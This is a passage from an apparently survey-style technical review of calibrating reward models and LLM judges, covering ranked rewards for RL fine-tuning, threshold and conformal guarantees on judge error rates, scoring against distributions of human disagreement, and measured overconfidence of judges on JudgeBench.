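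The test shows that the distribution of rewards differs from prompt to prompt, so no single β treats all prompts alike. It doesn't show that the rewards conflict with people's judgments, because a reward model with exactly correct Bradley-Terry probabilities would also fail unless the quality of the answers happened to be spread evenly on every prompt. Ten prompts are also too few to establish how common large departures are.

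The training procedure has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw 100 answers from the reference model and score them. The calibrated reward of a new answer is the share of the 100 that it beats, with ties counting half.
2. Apply a function Φ that suits the way people will use the model.
3. Train the model on the result with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the usual KL penalty.

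With 100 answers, there is at least a 95% chance that every estimated rank is within 0.14 of its true value. The developer generates these answers only once, before training. An answer that beats all 100 gets a reward of 1, so the model gains nothing in step 1 from improving on it.

The second step matters when people will run best-of-n on the finished model. Only the best answer in each batch then reaches the user, so the quality of the others doesn't matter. Balashankar and colleagues use Φ(u) = exp(10u) for best-of-4, which makes a rise from the 90th to the 100th percentile count about 150 times as much as one from the 40th to the 50th. For safety, they assume an attacker who samples several answers and keeps the most harmful one, so they use −exp(−10u), which gives the most weight to improving the worst answers.

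They tested the method on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation, using versions of Google's PaLM 2 as both the language model and the reward model. Compared with the best rival method, it raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation. It also raised the win rate against an attacker who keeps the worst of several answers by up to 5% on harmlessness. With ordinary sampling and without step 2, the method gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched the rivals on summarisation.

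The gains of 3 to 8% are the largest differences observed, and they reflect both ranking and the function Φ. Three of the competing methods (IPO, BonBon and BOND) already aim at a high win rate, and in theory their objectives correspond to training on C or its logarithm. The comparison is therefore better evidence about fitting the reward to best-of-n than about using ranked instead of raw rewards. A larger PaLM 2 model picked the winners, and it agreed with human preference labels only about 77% of the time. Balashankar and colleagues note that human raters often agree with one another no more than that, but a judge from the same family as the reward model may share its errors.

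They also report that calibration makes reward models less prone to learn false cues. They added a phrase such as "Sure" to the start of the preferred answers in the training data and the rejected answers in the test data. The calibrated reward model stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated one. But C keeps the order of a given reward model's scores, so it can't raise that model's pairwise accuracy. Any gain must come from how the calibrated model was trained, and the result is weak evidence for ranking itself.

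Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use nearly the same ranked reward in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, but for a different reason. They train the model by regression towards the optimum π*, which requires knowing Z(x). They calculate that, for normally distributed raw rewards and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z(x) would take about 10^40 samples. With ranked rewards, Z(x) is β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt.

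Their method had a pass rate of 32.7% on test cases for coding problems, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, its win rate with a Llama model was 1.4 and 2.8 points higher than the best of three competing methods on two datasets. With a Mistral model, it was only 0.4 points higher on one dataset and no higher on the other. Very rough ranks were sometimes sufficient. On one dataset, they compared each answer with a single reference answer, so its reward could only be 0 or 1.

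They also prove that, when β is small enough, the optimum is the same for a class of increasing functions applied to the ranks. In preliminary runs, though, taking the logarithm of the ranks made the results slightly worse. They attribute such differences to the path training takes towards an optimum it rarely reaches.

*Apertus* (2025), which presents a family of open multilingual language models, used this method. It ranked each answer against ten reference answers to the same prompt, using scores from a reward model for general preferences and from an LLM judge for a set of written values. Only the order of the judge's scores within a prompt affected training, so their calibration made no difference.

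## The case for controlling the error rate at a threshold

A user who accepts some verdicts and sends the rest to a person needs to know how many of the accepted verdicts are wrong, not whether every confidence value is right. On this view, the user should collect a few hundred human labels, measure how often the judge errs above each candidate threshold, and pick a threshold where the error rate is almost certainly low enough. A judge that reports 95% confidence on verdicts that are right 80% of the time does little harm here, because the user measures the 20% error rate from the labels instead of relying on the reported confidence.

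The order of the scores still matters, mainly because it affects how many verdicts the user can accept. If a judge is wrong 25% of the time and its confidence is pure noise, the error rate is 25% at every threshold, so no threshold can meet a 10% target.

### Choosing the threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, work this out for judges that compare two answers. The user sets two numbers. The first, α, is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people. The second, δ, is the acceptable chance that the procedure picks a bad threshold. A selective evaluator returns the judge's verdict if its confidence is at least λ and returns nothing otherwise. The user wants a λ for which

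P(verdict matches the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

and the procedure should find one with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose that 200 verdicts in the calibration set have a confidence of at least λ, and that people disagreed with 10 of them. The observed rate is 5%, but the true rate may be higher, since the sample could have been a lucky one. If the calibration pairs are independent draws from one source, the number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound on the true rate is then

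R⁺ = sup {R : P(Bin(200, R) ≤ 10) ≥ δ}.

This is the highest rate at which 10 or fewer disagreements would occur with probability δ. For δ = 0.1 it is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes if the target is 10% and fails if it is 7%. Even with no disagreements, a threshold must accept at least 22 verdicts to pass a 10% target, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

Users normally test many thresholds, and each test is another chance to be lucky. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass in m independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^m, which is 88% for 20 tests at δ = 0.1. Jung and colleagues avoid the problem with fixed-sequence testing, a method from clinical trials. They test the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, from the strictest to the loosest, and keep the last one before the first failure.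 With a 10% target, a calibration set might give these results:

| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 5.5% | pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% | pass |
| 0.85 | 260 | 18 | 6.9% | 9.4% | pass |
| 0.80 | 310 | 27 | 8.7% | 11.1% | fail |

The user accepts verdicts with a confidence of 0.85 or more. The observed error rate at a threshold of 0.80 is also below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%.

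Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold has a true disagreement rate of at most α. They derive the upper bound for a single threshold fixed in advance, then apply it to the chosen one, which depends on the data. The stopping rule justifies this step because the procedure can end on a threshold whose true rate exceeds α only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

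### A cascade of judges

The same test works for several judges in sequence. Jung and colleagues start with a cheap model, Mistral-7B, and pass a pair on to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then to GPT-4 Turbo whenever the current judge's confidence is below its threshold. If none of the three is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict.

The second judge's threshold is set using only the calibration pairs that the first judge passed to it. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. With three judges, there are three chances of choosing a bad threshold, so each judge's test uses δ/3 instead of δ. In the example, this raises the upper bound at 0.90 from 7.6% to about 8.7%.

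### Simulated Annotators

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score leaves few verdicts above the threshold. Jung and colleagues found that the usual scores were poor. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 72.4% of pairs, and the ECE was 0.217 for its token probabilities and 0.215 for its stated confidence.

Their replacement, Simulated Annotators, imitates a panel of raters. The user collects a few examples of past choices from each of N people and puts one person's examples in the prompt at a time, so that the judge answers N times. The confidence is the average probability of the more popular answer:

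c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, examples from person j).

If five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0.30, the confidence in A is their mean, 0.75. With five people and five examples from each, GPT-4 Turbo's expected calibration error (ECE) on AlpacaEval fell from 0.217 to 0.095, and its discrimination rose from 0.642 to 0.723. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.374 to 0.075.

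Most of the improvement in GPT-4's calibration seems to come from showing it examples and averaging over several prompts, rather than from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues kept the examples but assigned their labels at random, the ECE on AlpacaEval still fell to 0.113, achieving about 85% of the full reduction. The real labels mattered more on TL;DR, a collection of paired summaries. There the ECE was 0.196 with token probabilities, 0.079 with random labels and 0.039 with real ones.

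Jung and colleagues also used TL;DR for the main test of the guarantee. They set a target of 90% agreement with δ = 0.1, calibrated on 500 pairs, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, observed disagreement under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
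| Cascade with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Treating GPT-4's confidence as calibrated missed the target in more than half of the runs. So did the third method, which sets the threshold from labelled data but ignores sampling error. It leaves no margin for that error, so it misses the target about half the time. The cascade had nearly the same coverage and met the target about as often as expected for the chosen δ, but it left 44% of the pairs without a verdict.

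The cascade's cost depends on the number of simulated annotators. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers, the cascade reached an 85% target with 63.2% coverage, and GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. But with five annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

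### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a related family of methods that turns any model's output into a set or range with a known chance of containing the truth. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply it to judges that rate a text from 1 to 5. In its simplest form, it takes three steps:

1. For each of n labelled texts, record the absolute gap between the judge's rating and the human rating.
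2. Sort the gaps and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 texts and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest.
3. Put that gap on both sides of the judge's next rating. If the gap is 0.8 and the rating is 3.6, the interval runs from 2.8 to 4.4.

This works because the gap for the new text is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The old and new cases need only be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change the probability of any outcome. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but it usually fails when the calibration texts come from one chatbot and the new texts from another.

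For pairwise judges, SCOPE uses this reasoning to set an acceptance threshold. Badshah and colleagues add 1 − α for each wrong verdict among the accepted calibration verdicts, subtract α for each right one, and require a total of −1 or less. With a 10% target, the number of wrong verdicts plus one can be at most a tenth of the number accepted. A threshold that accepts ten wrong verdicts therefore qualifies only if it accepts at least 110 verdicts in total, whereas the binomial test requires about 152. SCOPE then takes the loosest threshold that qualifies. In the table of thresholds above, it would choose 0.80, which the binomial test rejected, because the number of wrong verdicts plus one is 28 and a tenth of the number accepted is 31.

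SCOPE can use the looser rule because its guarantee is weaker. That guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, while Jung and colleagues' holds for the particular set the user has drawn, with probability 1 − δ. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, with 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks and 1,000 random splits, the error rate at a 10% target averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%. Because the average was so close to the limit, many single runs probably exceeded it. The runs varied most for the weakest judge.

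Coverage varied widely with the judge and the target error rate. On MT-Bench with a 10% target, SCOPE accepted 24.6% of verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 54.3% from Llama 70B. With a 5% target, it accepted only 1.8% and 7.2%. Badshah and colleagues report up to 2.4 times the coverage of a simple threshold set from observed error rates, but that baseline used the token probability from one ordering of the answers, while SCOPE used the average over both orderings. The extra coverage must come from this better score, since SCOPE's rule is stricter.

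Sheng and colleagues compared nine conformal methods for ratings, more elaborate than the one above, with a target of 90% coverage. They used 1,600 human-rated summaries, half of them for calibration. With one of the best methods, the intervals around GPT-4o mini's factual consistency ratings averaged 0.69 points wide and contained the human rating 90.9% of the time. For coherence, the intervals averaged 2.62 points on a scale that spans only 4, so a user would learn mainly that the judge's coherence rating carries little information.

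On four reasoning datasets of about 200 examples each, the same method's intervals contained the human rating only 84 to 86% of the time, and another method's only 69 to 79%. Small calibration sets, which Sheng and colleagues suggest as the cause, can't alone explain the shortfall, because the theorem guarantees at least 90% coverage on average for a calibration set of any size. The way they fitted some of the methods probably broke the theorem's conditions. Widening each interval to the nearest possible ratings, so that 2.2 to 3.9 becomes 2 to 4, recovered most of the lost coverage.

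They also tried using the midpoint of the interval as a corrected score. For the fluency of summaries, this cut the mean squared error of GPT-4o mini's ratings from 3.91 to 0.44. The midpoint's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.33, barely above the 0.32 for an average of the possible ratings weighted by the judge's probabilities. The midpoint thus mostly corrected the level of the ratings, as recalibration does. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends this kind of interval to several judges working together.

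### When risk doesn't fall as confidence rises

Jung and colleagues assume that disagreement tends to fall as the threshold rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that it doesn't always. With Llama3-8B as the judge on Chatbot Arena, stricter thresholds on the Simulated Annotators score did not consistently increase agreement with people.

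A more recent judge failed more starkly, though on an artificial task. Lail (2026, *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict 100 rolls of three-sided dice from descriptions of varying detail. The model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description let it predict the rolls almost perfectly. Keeping only predictions above a high confidence threshold would have kept some of the worst and discarded the best.

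As a remedy, Jin and colleagues train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. It learns from pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and training pushes the first score above the second by at least some margin. A wide margin separates the cases better but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the procedure adjusts the margin during training. The network's inputs are the judge's probabilities under every subset of each simulated annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, this takes 155 prompts for each case, compared with five for Simulated Annotators. Training also took about 3,000 extra examples per dataset.

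They tested two cascades on four datasets, with a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.1, so at least 90% of runs should have met the target. The table gives the share that did.

| Dataset | Simulated Annotators, first cascade | Trained score, first cascade | Simulated Annotators, second cascade | Trained score, second cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
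| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The trained score did better in all eight comparisons, and coverage was equal or higher. But coverage reached 90% only in the two settings where Simulated Annotators had already reached it.

*Learn then Test* (2021) shows that fixed-sequence testing controls the error for any order of thresholds, and that a poor order only makes it less likely to find the good ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't rely on falling risk, which Jin and colleagues present as a necessary assumption. Suppose the earlier example had a fifth threshold, 0.75, that would accept 400 verdicts with 30 disagreements. Its upper bound of about 9.5% would pass, but the procedure has already stopped at 0.80. The user loses 140 verdicts they could have accepted, but the error rate stays under control.

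So something else must explain most of the shortfall in the table. The test sets may have been small enough for measured agreement to fall below 85% when true agreement was above it. Or the procedure may have continued past a failed threshold and kept a looser one that passed, which would invalidate the guarantee unless risk falls steadily. The published results aren't enough to tell which it was.

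### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits the average error rate of the accepted verdicts as a group, so a policy that meets it isn't necessarily the cheapest. In the example, the user accepts 260 verdicts, and the 60 least confident have a confidence between 0.85 and 0.90. People disagreed with 8 of those 60, or 13%, which is above the 10% target. At the earlier prices of 1 for a review and 10 for an error, accepting the 60 costs 80 and reviewing them costs 60, so the user should review them even though the guarantee allows accepting them. To find this out, the user has to estimate the error rate in a narrow band of confidence, which is the purpose of calibration.

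The accepted group can also contain a subgroup with a much higher error rate. Suppose 200 of the 260 accepted verdicts are about general chat, with 4 disagreements, and 60 are about mathematics, with 14 disagreements. The overall rate is still 6.9%, but the judge is wrong on 23% of the mathematics verdicts. Testing each subject separately would reveal this, but each subject would need its own calibration set.

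The guarantee also no longer holds if new cases differ from the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild shift on Chatbot Arena by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met each target in more than 90% of runs, with somewhat lower coverage. However, both sets of answers came from the same platform, so the users and their questions were similar. Moving to a different task is a harder test, and Badshah and colleagues warn that changes to the prompt or models that adapt to the judge may also weaken the guarantee. The same caution applies when an operator uses such a test to limit a safety classifier's false-positive rate.

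The guarantee also doesn't cover the pairs on which the judge abstains. Jung and colleagues had three to five people label each of 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena. On pairs where the cascade gave a verdict, an average of 90% of the raters chose the majority answer, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained. Some of the pairs it abstained on are therefore hard because people disagree about them, and a stronger judge or one more human label won't settle those. Lail argues that experts should spend their time on cases where the judge lacks knowledge, and that a single uncertainty score can't distinguish these from cases where the experts themselves would disagree.

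## The case that human disagreement changes the target

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If a judge passes this pair to an expert, the expert only adds one more opinion. Most of the methods described so far would score the judge's verdict as right or wrong against a single label. On the fourth view, a single label is the wrong target where people really differ, so the judge should report 60%, and users should check its probabilities against the full distribution of human judgments.

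### Why the majority label fails

Take 100 pairs, each with the same 60/40 split, and two judges that always choose A. One reports 100% confidence and the other 60%.

| Confidence in A | Matches the majority | ECE against the majority | Matches a random person | ECE against a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.40 | 60% | 0 |

Both judges reach the same verdict, but scoring them against the majority label gives a perfect score to the judge whose confidence does not reflect the split among human raters and penalises the one whose confidence does.

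Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make the general argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They imagine an oracle, a classifier that knows what share of people choose each label. Its top label always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100% at every level of confidence. Its confidence equals the majority's share, which is below 100% whenever anyone disagrees. The oracle's ECE is therefore the average share of people who chose a different label. To reduce its ECE to zero, the oracle would have to replace the correct shares with 100% confidence in the majority label.

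They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is true, false or neither, given a context. Its creators chose items on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. In one item, raters had to decide whether a woman making a design on a loom is sewing, and 35 said yes, 34 said no and 31 said neither. On one part of the dataset, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25 and RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, had an ECE of 0.14. A user who compared the two on ECE would therefore pick RoBERTa, although it matched the majority only 74% of the time.

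The oracle's 0.25 also means that, on average, 75% of raters chose the majority label on these items. No judge could match a randomly chosen rater more often than that, so a user who set a 90% target for agreement with individual raters could meet it only if the judge abstained on many items.

The problem is the majority label, not calibration itself. The oracle's ECE would be zero, apart from sampling noise, if it were measured against the label of one randomly drawn rater per item. But ECE can be zero even when errors on single items are large, so Baan and colleagues measure the error item by item.

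Most datasets don't reliably record the true majority. Five raters drawn from a population split 60/40 in favour of A will produce a majority for A only 68% of the time. If the population is evenly split, at least four of the five will agree 37.5% of the time, which makes the item look settled. Near-even splits are common in safety labelling. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found that raters split nearly evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on about a quarter of conversations, and warned that the usual three to five raters could easily miss these splits.

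### Scoring a predicted distribution

The judge can instead predict the share of people who would choose each label. Baan and colleagues score the prediction by its total variation distance from the human shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the judge predicts 80%, 10% and 10% for three labels and the raters split 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3. They also compare the order of the labels and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Comparing entropy alone would not reveal that a judge gave 60% to the wrong answer, because entropy doesn't depend on which label gets which probability.

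Temperature scaling looked less effective under these measures. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, even though Baan and colleagues had tuned the temperature on the test data. Scaling reduced the worst errors by softening every prediction, including those that had already matched the raters.

Ordered ratings need a distance that accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If every rater gives a summary 4 out of 5, a judge that predicts all 5s and one that predicts all 1s have the same total variation distance from the raters, since neither overlaps with them. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability would have to move, so it is 1 for the first judge and 3 for the second. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report of a shared task on learning from disagreement, uses the Wasserstein distance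 for ordered scales and the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, for some of its other datasets.

### Training a judge to predict the split

*Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) fine-tunes judges on the distribution of human labels. It reads the judge's probabilities q from the logits of the verdict token and compares them with the share of raters who chose each label, p, using the KL divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ). Suppose five raters split 3–1–1 across three labels. A judge that gives these labels 98%, 1% and 1% has a divergence of 0.90, and one that gives them 70%, 15% and 15% has a divergence of 0.02, though both give the same verdict.

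The training loss is a weighted sum of this divergence and the ordinary loss on the majority label. Because a handful of raters gives only a rough estimate of the true shares, each training step first shifts the shares, within a small radius, in the direction that raises the loss most. It then updates the judge on the shifted shares to keep it from overfitting to the particular raters who labeled each item.

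The preprint *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* compares this approach with the untrained judge and with fine-tuning on majority labels alone, using a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy means agreement with the most common human label.

| Dataset | KL, untrained | KL, majority labels | KL, distributions | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
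| MNLI (inference) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SummEval (ratings) | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench (preferences) | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

Training on label distributions improved the probabilities and left the verdicts almost unchanged. The gain was smallest on MT-Bench, where some comparisons have only one human label, so the distribution puts 100% on whatever that person chose. The experiment also lacks a recalibrated baseline. Temperature scaling the judge trained on majority labels might have closed part of the gap with little extra compute.

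Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, did include that baseline, and they show that a judge can learn the split without several labels per item. Their judge writes a probability p that people prefer B, and reinforcement learning rewards it with 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if a single rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer B, the average reward is

1 − 0.6(1 − p)² − 0.4p²,

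which is highest at p = 0.6. Reporting 100% earns 0.60 on average, and reporting 60% earns 0.76. The judge never sees the 60% itself, but over many similar items honest reporting pays best.

Two judges were trained on 50,000 labels each, one by reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. For Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the mean squared error against the label shares was 0.116 with raw token probabilities, 0.097 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.076 after reinforcement learning. Temperature scaling alone reached 0.084, better than supervised fine-tuning, and gave a slightly lower expected calibration error than either training method. But it left agreement with the majority label at 81%, while reinforcement learning raised agreement to 87%.

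Li and colleagues conclude that collecting one label for each of many items is better than collecting many labels for each of fewer items. But the two judges also differed in training method, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the labeling. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to play randomly chosen personas. The results therefore show that a judge can learn a distribution from single votes, but not how well it would learn the distribution of real people's votes.

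### Ignorance and disagreement

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers sometimes read a probability as the model's chance of being wrong and sometimes as the split among people. The two readings involve different kinds of uncertainty. More knowledge would remove epistemic uncertainty, whereas aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the case itself. A judge might give a probability near 50% because it has no idea which proof is correct, which is epistemic uncertainty, or because it knows people are evenly divided over two poems, which is purely aleatoric.

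Ambiguity and difficulty are easy to confuse in annotation data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that LLMs agreed much less with people on texts that people disagreed about, and that the models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the text or the labelling instructions. Texts that have a right answer but are hard for everyone would produce a similar pattern.

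Lail separates the two with a small statistical model. The judge predicts the shares, and the model treats this prediction as if it were λ labels already collected, where λ is called the trust. If the judge predicts 60% for A and 40% for B with a trust of 5, the prediction counts as three votes for A and two for B, and the model then adds real labels to these counts. Formally, the belief about the true shares is a Dirichlet distribution with the vote counts as its parameters.

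The entropy of the expected shares is then the sum of two terms. The first is the average entropy of the true shares under this belief, which measures disagreement. The second is the information that one more label would give about the shares, which measures ignorance. In the second row below, people have added 45 real labels, 27 of them for A.

| Evidence | Expected share for A | Total entropy | Disagreement | Ignorance |
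|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's prediction, worth 5 labels | 60% | 0.673 | 0.583 | 0.090 |
| Prediction plus 45 real labels | 60% | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.010 |

A rule that sends the highest-entropy items to experts would treat these two items alike. Under Lail's formula for squared error, one more label is worth G / (λ + n + 1)², where n is the number of real labels and G depends only on the expected shares. That makes a label worth about 72 times as much on the first item as on the second.

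Lail fits the trust placed in the judge by regression on the labels already collected, using features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how closely an item resembles labelled ones. The fit requires no further calls to the judge and no access to its internals.

On the dice task described earlier, where the true answers are known, the estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. The estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness. Plain entropy also tracked the error fairly well, at 0.57, and the regression's inputs included how informative each die's description was, which real tasks rarely supply.

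The harder test used 3,113 ChaosNLI items, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. Lail held out half of each item's 100 labels for scoring, revealed between 0 and 10 labels per item, and used each rule to choose a tenth of the items for extra labels. The table shows how much each rule reduced the total Manhattan distance from the label shares in the held-out half.

| Items chosen by | Error removed |
|---|---|
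| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |

Ranking items by entropy did no better than chance, which is a serious problem for the common practice of escalating whatever looks uncertain. The evidence for the model itself is weaker, because labelling the items with the fewest labels did about as well (the 95% interval for the difference was −6.3 to +7.1). Lail's planned main comparison, which ranked items by the value of one more label, removed 12.7 and did not clearly beat entropy.

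The tie arose because the fitted trust was nearly the same for every item, about five labels, so the estimated ignorance mostly reflected how many labels an item already had. When most items have no labels yet, label counts give no guidance, and the method would depend on knowing which items are unfamiliar to the judge. Lail notes that no public dataset has both varying familiarity and enough labels per item to test this.

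### Tasks with one answer, and the price of raters

Many graded tasks have a right answer regardless of what raters think, so a judge that matches the raters can be badly wrong, as in the earlier example of a flawed proof that 70% of raters prefer. The 2024 paper by Baan and colleagues draws on a distinction between labelling that invites each rater's own view and labelling that prescribes one standard. Under a prescribed standard, differences between raters count as errors, and ordinary calibration against the correct label is the right test. The argument against majority labels applies only to tasks with several legitimate answers, so a benchmark that includes both kinds of task needs to have each item marked by kind.

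Some variation in ratings comes from carelessness, even on matters of taste. In the safety study, 19 raters judged some conversations twice, and 11 of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. A judge trained to match the raw shares of raters who gave each answer also learns to reproduce this noise.

Checking the shares also takes many raters. If the true split is 60/40, an estimate from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and one from 100 raters still has 5. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgements and found that, even with 1,000 items, telling the models apart by mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, on one dataset, the best number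 of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked each rater's habits across items. If the aim is only to rank systems, more raters per item may be a poor use of money. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found rankings more stable when a fixed budget was spent on one rating for each of n documents rather than two for each of n/2.

If a share s of people prefer A and a judge gives A probability p, the judge's expected Brier score against one random person's label is (p − s)² + s(1 − s). The second term is the same for every judge, so one label per item, over enough items, can show which of two judges is closer to the human shares. These labels can't show how far off either judge is, because the second term is unknown.

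The remaining objection is that a judge's exact probability doesn't always affect the outcome. Best-of-n returns A whether the judge's probability that A is better is 60% or 99%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does respond to the difference, and a model trained on calibrated rewards can end up producing A 60% of the time.

Yet matching the split may not be what users want. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a model that gives answers in those proportions gives a random person their preferred answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives A does so 60% of the time. The distribution is more useful when the split depends on something visible in the prompt. If the 40% are mostly people who asked for a short answer, a judge that takes the request into account can predict B for them and A for everyone else, instead of reporting 60% for A in both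 groups.

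## How overconfident LLM judges are

In August 2025 Tian and colleagues tested how well 14 models are calibrated as judges on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. They measured each judge's confidence by what it stated, by the share of ten sampled replies that agreed and, for eight models, by the probability of the verdict token. The table shows ten of the models. Accuracy comes from the test with stated confidence, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points.

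| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 31.0 | 15.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 36.2 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
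| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

The judges differ far more in accuracy than in stated confidence. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum lies between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 models, while their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. For ten of the models, the sum is within four points of 89%, so ranking these judges by calibration is nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy.

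### How accuracy falls below 50%

Six of the 14 models scored below 50%, although guessing between two answers should be right about half the time. The cause is more likely JudgeBench's scoring rule than a real preference for wrong answers. The rule counts a verdict as wrong if it changes when the answers swap places, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. If Mistral-Nemo really preferred the wrong answer on 80% of pairs, a user could reverse its verdicts and have a better judge than Qwen3-235B. Tian and colleagues do not spell out their scoring, but GPT-4o's accuracy in their token-probability test was 50.86%, exactly what Tan and colleagues found for GPT-4o under JudgeBench's rule with a plain prompt.

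The rule inflates the ECE more when a judge contradicts itself more often. The accuracy of a judge's single replies is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share on which it contradicts itself. If Mistral-Nemo's single replies were right half the time, it would contradict itself on 59% of pairs, and its ECE against single-reply accuracy would be about 45 points instead of 74.

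In their test of JEV, Li and colleagues also ran two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, once on each of the same 350 pairs. They found accuracies of 71.7% and 64.0%, compared with the 63.1% and 55.7% that Tian and colleagues reported. Against the higher accuracies, the two models' stated confidence is too high by about 18 and 24 points, instead of 26 and 33. This correction is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that the scoring rule produced a quarter to a third of the overconfidence in these judges.

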